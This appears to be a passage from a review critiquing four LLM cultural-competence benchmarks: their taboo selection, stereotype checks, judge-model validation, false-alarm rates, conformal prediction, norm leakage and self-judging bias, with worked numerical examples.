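*CultureConverse* uses 58 subgroups to address the problem, and weights them equally so that small communities count as much as large ones. But the harness selects taboos by country and topic, not by subgroup. One taboo for Brunei, taken from a US government guide for business travellers, is expecting restaurants to serve alcohol. A Chinese Christian persona in Brunei can receive it as readily as a Malay Muslim one. That does little harm here, because the entry is about a law that applies to everyone, but it does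 more harm when a taboo belongs to one community. This may be why the assistant for the Christian woman in Borneo lost points for suggesting a gift of tuak.

Dividing countries into subgroups also leaves less evidence for each group. The background material for *CultureConverse* includes 56,898 Wikipedia passages tagged for Japan but only 1,380 for Brunei, and the Brunei passages have to cover three subgroups.

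### The review of 100 scenarios

Liu and colleagues had people from the relevant cultures review 20 scenarios for each of their five countries. The reviewers rated 96 percent as plausible and 90 percent as free of stereotyping. This check is valuable because none of the other three studies asked members of the cultures about stereotypes in its scenarios, but it covers less than the percentages suggest.

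The reviewers judged plausibility by saying whether such a profile and setting were "possible" or "impossible", or that they were unsure. They were instructed not to penalise unusual characteristics, so a scenario could be judged possible without being typical. The questions covered the characters and settings but not the norms. A reviewer from New Zealand could accept that a logistics director like Stacey might exist without agreeing that she would turn down a good contract because the other side had left out one item of etiquette.

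The stereotyping result looks worse for one country than for the whole set. Ten of the 100 scenarios did not pass, and Liu and colleagues write that the flagged cases mainly involved the roles of Japanese women. If that means at least six of the ten, then 30 percent or more of the 20 Japanese scenarios had a problem. Japan also has more scenarios than any other country, 359 of the 1,264. With six failures in the Japanese sample and four in the other 80, the estimate for the full collection would be

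0.284 × 0.30 + 0.716 × 0.05 = 0.121,

or about 12 percent instead of 10. The exact figure is uncertain with so few cases. It would still be worth removing the flagged type of scenario from the Japanese set and checking whether the low scores for Japan change.

### Controlled comparison and rewarded stereotypes

Pham and colleagues defend fixed norms as a way to compare agents under controlled conditions. They warn against treating a score as a statement about real people or as guidance on correct behaviour. But every model is tested on the same list, including any outdated norms, so a model that breaks far more of the listed norms than another probably does have a problem.

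This defence works if errors in the list affect all models about equally. Stereotypes don't, because models differ in how readily they act on them. Suppose that 15 percent of the norms on a list are stereotypes that most members of the culture would reject. Model A follows 80 percent of the genuine norms and 20 percent of the stereotypes. Model B follows 75 percent of the genuine norms but 90 percent of the stereotypes. Their scores are

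A: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71
B: 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.77.

Model B scores higher even though it does worse on the genuine norms and is much more inclined to stereotype. Training a model to score higher on such a list would make it more like B. Pham and colleagues recognise the danger of treating culture as a fixed set of rules and reinforcing stereotypes, and they encourage later users to record disagreement about norms. Adding conversation partners who reject the usual custom, as *CCBENCH* does with its health queries, would reveal the stereotyping in a model like B.

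So fixed norms can reasonably be used to find large differences and diagnose particular failures, but they are a poor basis for ranking models a few points apart or deciding that a model is ready for use in a particular country.

### How researchers checked the judges

All four studies compared their judge with human beings, but in different ways.

| Study | Judge model | Sample | Human checkers | Result |
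|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 450 dialogues | Two graduate students with a background in social psychology | 84 to 92% correct, depending on the score |
| Pham and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 200 norm judgments | Not described | F1 of 89.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | 60 dialogues | Two evaluators | 91.7% of verdicts accepted |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 60 dialogues | Two evaluators | 73.3% of verdicts accepted |
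| *CultureConverse* | GPT-5 mini | 1,250 dialogues | 42 people matched by region and language | 90.1% of scores within one point |

Wu and colleagues write that GPT-4o was more than 88 percent accurate, but that is true only of the value score, at 92 percent. Accuracy was 88 percent for awareness and commonsense knowledge and 84 percent for behaviour. These figures are respectable. Based on the published scores of the models in the sample, someone who gave every conversation a 1 for behaviour would have been right only about 55 percent of the time. The 84 percent also helps clarify how the scale was used, given the reversed middle levels in the judge's prompt noted earlier. If the students and GPT-4o had used different versions of the scale, they would have disagreed on nearly every conversation in the middle levels, and more than half of all the conversations fall there. They must have used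 the same version, though it remains unclear which.

The 450 dialogues came from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and five Llama models. None came from GPT-4.1, which had the highest behaviour score, or from any Qwen model. A judge that is accurate on Llama 2's blunt mistakes may be less accurate on a newer model's smoother prose.

The F1 score that Pham and colleagues report is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision P is the share of the judge's reported violations that the human annotators confirmed, here 87.9 percent. Recall R is the share of the violations found by humans that the judge also found, 90.9 percent. Neither figure reveals how often the judge reports a violation when there was none. This false-alarm rate is

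f = R × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of real violations in the test sample. If half of the 200 items were violations, f was 12.5 percent. If only a fifth were, f was 3.1 percent. Pham and colleagues do not give the share.

The difference matters because a resident at lunch breaks few of the norms on the restaurant's list. Suppose the agent breaks two of 20 norms. With a false-alarm rate of 12.5 percent, the judge would on average detect 1.8 of the two real violations and report 18 × 0.125 = 2.25 false ones. More than half of the violations it reported would be false, despite an F1 of 89 on a balanced sample.

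Liu and colleagues had two evaluators review the judge's verdicts, and counted a verdict as wrong if either evaluator rejected it. This is a strict standard, but people who see a verdict before forming their own may be inclined to accept it. The gap between Gemma and Qwen is too large to be chance. But each judge scored conversations in which it had also played the partner, so we can't tell whether Qwen judged badly or produced conversations that were harder to judge.

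The sampled conversations also had unusually high scores. Across both judges, 62.5 percent received a positive score, so the average was at least 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. In the main experiment, the same three learners averaged between −0.17 and 0.13 with the basic prompt. The check therefore includes relatively few of the negative verdicts that largely determine the published scores.

*CultureConverse* has the most thorough validation, with three independent ratings for each dialogue. GPT-5 mini differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.581 points on the five-point scale, while pairs of humans differed by 0.727. This doesn't show that the model was better than a person, because a consensus of three contains less noise than a single rating. If each person's random error has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two people has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the difference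 between one person and the average of three others has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/3). Multiplying 0.727 by the ratio of the second to the first gives 0.59, so GPT-5 mini did about as well as a fourth human rater would have.

GPT-5 mini was slightly stricter than people overall, by 0.126 points, which the researchers see as protection against inflated scores. The breakdown by score is less reassuring because the judge, though stricter on helpfulness, was 0.168 points more lenient on harmlessness, which should drop when an assistant breaks a taboo. The breakdown covers the six five-point scores but not the yes-or-no verdict on violations, which responds more clearly to cultural mistakes.

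### Whether the annotators belonged to the cultures

Only *CultureConverse* matched the people who checked its judge to the region and language of the dialogues. Wu and colleagues' two students had to assess conversations drawn from a benchmark of 60 countries, and neither Pham nor Liu and their colleagues identify their annotators' cultures. (Liu and colleagues' reviewers from the five countries assessed the scenarios, not the judge.)

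Checking some verdicts takes little knowledge of the culture. If the written norm is that 27 April is King's Day, any careful reader can check whether Sasha mentioned it, and an outsider can usually tell whether a guest brought lilies. In these cases the checkers confirm only that the judge applied the norm correctly, not that the norm is true.

Annotators need to know the culture to check other verdicts. Liu and colleagues' judge gives −1 if the learner "committed any cultural faux pas", even one that is not on the list of norms. A reply that sounds pleasantly direct to a British annotator may sound abrupt to a Japanese one. If both the judge and the annotator miss this, their agreement counts as evidence that the judge is accurate. The true accuracy of such verdicts could therefore be lower than 91.7 percent, or higher if the annotators rejected verdicts that someone from the culture would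 have accepted.

### How a judge can create a difference between cultures

A judge that performs well on average can still favour one culture over another. Suppose an agent violates the norm in 20 percent of conversations in each of two cultures. The judge catches 91 percent of the violations in both, about the recall that Pham and colleagues report. But it wrongly flags 5 percent of the acceptable conversations from the first culture and 15 percent of those from the second, perhaps because it mistakes the second culture's ordinary directness for rudeness.

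The observed violation rate is

o = sv + f(1 − v),

where v is the true rate, s is the share of violations the judge catches and f is the false-alarm rate. For the two cultures this gives

first culture: 0.91 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.222
second culture: 0.91 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.302.

The agent appears to behave 8 points worse toward the second culture, but the entire difference comes from the judge. Running more conversations would reduce the random error in the scores but would not remove the judge's bias.

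A researcher who knows s and f for each culture can recover the true rate with v = (o − f)/(s − f). For the second culture, this is (0.302 − 0.15)/(0.91 − 0.15) = 0.20. But f is hard to measure separately for each culture. Telling a false-alarm rate of 5 percent from one of 15 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 140 conversations from each culture that people have labelled acceptable. Pham and colleagues' 200 test items, split evenly across their eleven nationalities, would give about 18 each, including the violations.

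*CultureConverse* is the only one of the four to publish how its judge's errors vary by country. Compared with human raters, GPT-5 mini scored conversations 0.447 points lower for Vietnam, 0.296 lower for China and 0.294 lower for Korea, but 0.089 higher for Japan. The differences for Vietnam and Japan are 0.536 points apart, more than three times the 0.165-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring subgroups that the researchers interpret as bias in the assistant. Some of this variation may come from the human raters, since Vietnamese annotators might be more generous than Japanese ones. Either way, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two countries is not good evidence that an assistant serves one of them worse.

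Comparisons between models in the same culture are safer because the same f applies, provided the judge treats the models alike. If f were 15 percent for two models, a true gap of 10 points between them would shrink to 10 × (0.91 − 0.15) = 7.6 points, but their order would stay the same.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Pham and colleagues tried to quantify their verifier's uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The user chooses an acceptable risk, such as 5 percent, and the method makes the set large enough to contain a correct answer at least 95 percent of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the set can only be "yes", "no" or both, which is not very informative. They therefore used a version for language models in which each candidate answer includes a verdict and a written rationale.

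The verifier generates answers until the best one in the set reaches a threshold. The program scores each answer's quality by the probability the model assigned to its words, adjusted for length, and rejects low-quality answers and near-copies of earlier ones. For norm violations and each of the verifier's other four tasks, the researchers chose the thresholds using 200 cases labelled by people, then tested the method on the other 200. They tested six levels of acceptable risk, from 5 to 35 percent, and the share of sets without a verdict that matched the human label never exceeded the chosen level.

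The guarantee is genuine, but a set can satisfy it by containing both verdicts. One answer that finds a violation and another that finds none will always include the right one between them. Even a judge that tossed a coin would produce at least one correct verdict in five attempts with a probability of

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 0.969,

which is enough for a risk level of 5 percent. The norm adherence score needs a single verdict for each norm, and the guarantee does not cover the choice between two conflicting ones. The method would be more useful for deciding which cases to send to a person, namely those whose sets contain both verdicts. The number of such cases would show how much human work a trustworthy score requires.

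The guarantee also applies to the average over cases like those used to set the thresholds, not to each culture separately. Suppose Filipino residents account for 1.7 percent of cases, their share of the town's population, and the set contains the right verdict for only half of them. If the rate for everyone else is 95.8 percent, the overall rate is still 95 percent. A new agent that writes in an unfamiliar style could also weaken the guarantee, because its conversations would not resemble the cases used to set the thresholds.

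"Correct" here means matching the human annotator. If CultureBank contains a false norm and the annotator applies it as written, the method will reproduce the mistake, and its reliability guarantee will still hold. Conformal prediction can help with an inconsistent judge, but it cannot detect a false norm.

### How often the partner gives the norm away

Of the four, only Liu and colleagues report a rate of norm leakage. They had GPT-6 Luna examine 60 conversations in which the learner had received a positive score, and it found leakage in the dialogue of five (8.3 percent). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 18 percent.

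The instructions for GPT-6 Luna distinguish between leaks in which the partner states the rule or the expected behaviour and leaks in which the partner describes the learner doing something the learner never did. If the norm is to finish the fruit on one's plate, for example, the partner might write that it watches its guest eat the last slice, and the judge could then credit the learner. The published rate seems to cover only the first kind of leak.

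Leaks at this rate can't explain the main result. If half of all conversations succeed and 8.3 percent of those successes are due to a leak, counting them as failures would lower the share of successes by about 4 percentage points. Gemma4-E4B's reputation score rose by 0.21 with session-level memory, and leaks could contribute to that rise only if they became more common in later meetings.

The check left out failed conversations, where leaks could matter more. Suppose Stacey lets slip in the first meeting that she likes people to be clear about terms, then refuses because the learner missed another norm. The learner reads the transcript and writes the rule in its notes. In the second meeting it succeeds without any new leak, so it appears to have inferred a rule that Stacey had told it. Checking the first meetings of all learners that later improved would show how often this happens.

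The other designs need a separate check for whether the dialogue reveals the norms. In *SocialCC*, the partner's later questions sometimes reveal the custom. In the town, residents are told to argue against norms, which may require mentioning them.

### One model as partner and judge

Liu and colleagues point out that Gemma 4 31B keeps no information from its role as partner when it acts as judge. It therefore has no access to what Stacey was thinking, but it may still interpret the norm the same way in both roles.

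Suppose the model takes "be clear about your intentions" to mean that a visitor should open with a price, which a real New Zealander might find pushy. Playing Stacey, the model refuses until the learner opens with a price, and as the judge it then gives full marks for doing so. The learner's reputation improves as it learns the model's misreading. If a partner misreads 10 percent of norms and an independent judge misreads a random 10 percent, both will misread about 1 percent of norms. If the same model plays both roles, the figure could be close to 10 percent.

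The simulated town and *CultureConverse* also use one model for both roles. In all four studies, the model with the best overall result came from the same company as the judge. GPT-4.1 had the best behaviour score when judged by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when judged by Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma4-E4B when judged by Gemma 4 31B, and GPT-5 mini when judged by itself.

This pattern is suspicious but proves little. Several winners were among the newest or largest models in their comparison and might have won with any judge. Researchers also tend to pick a strong model as the judge, and the companies that make such models usually make other strong ones.

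*CultureConverse* went furthest in testing alternatives, comparing 11 possible judges with human ratings of the same dialogues. The share of scores within one point of the human ratings ranged from 45.0 percent for Grok 4.20 to 90.1 percent for GPT-5 mini. Combining three judges reduced the average error only slightly, from 0.581 to 0.540, and lowered the share within one point to 86.4 percent. The researchers concluded that a single judge was good enough. However, GPT-5 mini had also written the assistant's side of every dialogue in that sample. Every judge scored the dialogues lower than people did, and GPT-5 mini was one of the two that came closest to the human average. It may have been a more accurate judge, or a bias toward its own writing may have raised its scores closer to the human ones.

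Having people rate dialogues from several assistants would distinguish these explanations. If GPT-5 mini overrates only its own dialogues, its scores will be too high relative to the human ratings for those dialogues but not for Qwen's or Mistral's. Liu and colleagues could run a similar test on their existing transcripts by having a judge from another company score those with a Gemma partner and having Gemma score those with a Qwen partner. This would distinguish a bad judge from a bad partner, which the comparison of 91.7 and 73.3 percent cannot do.
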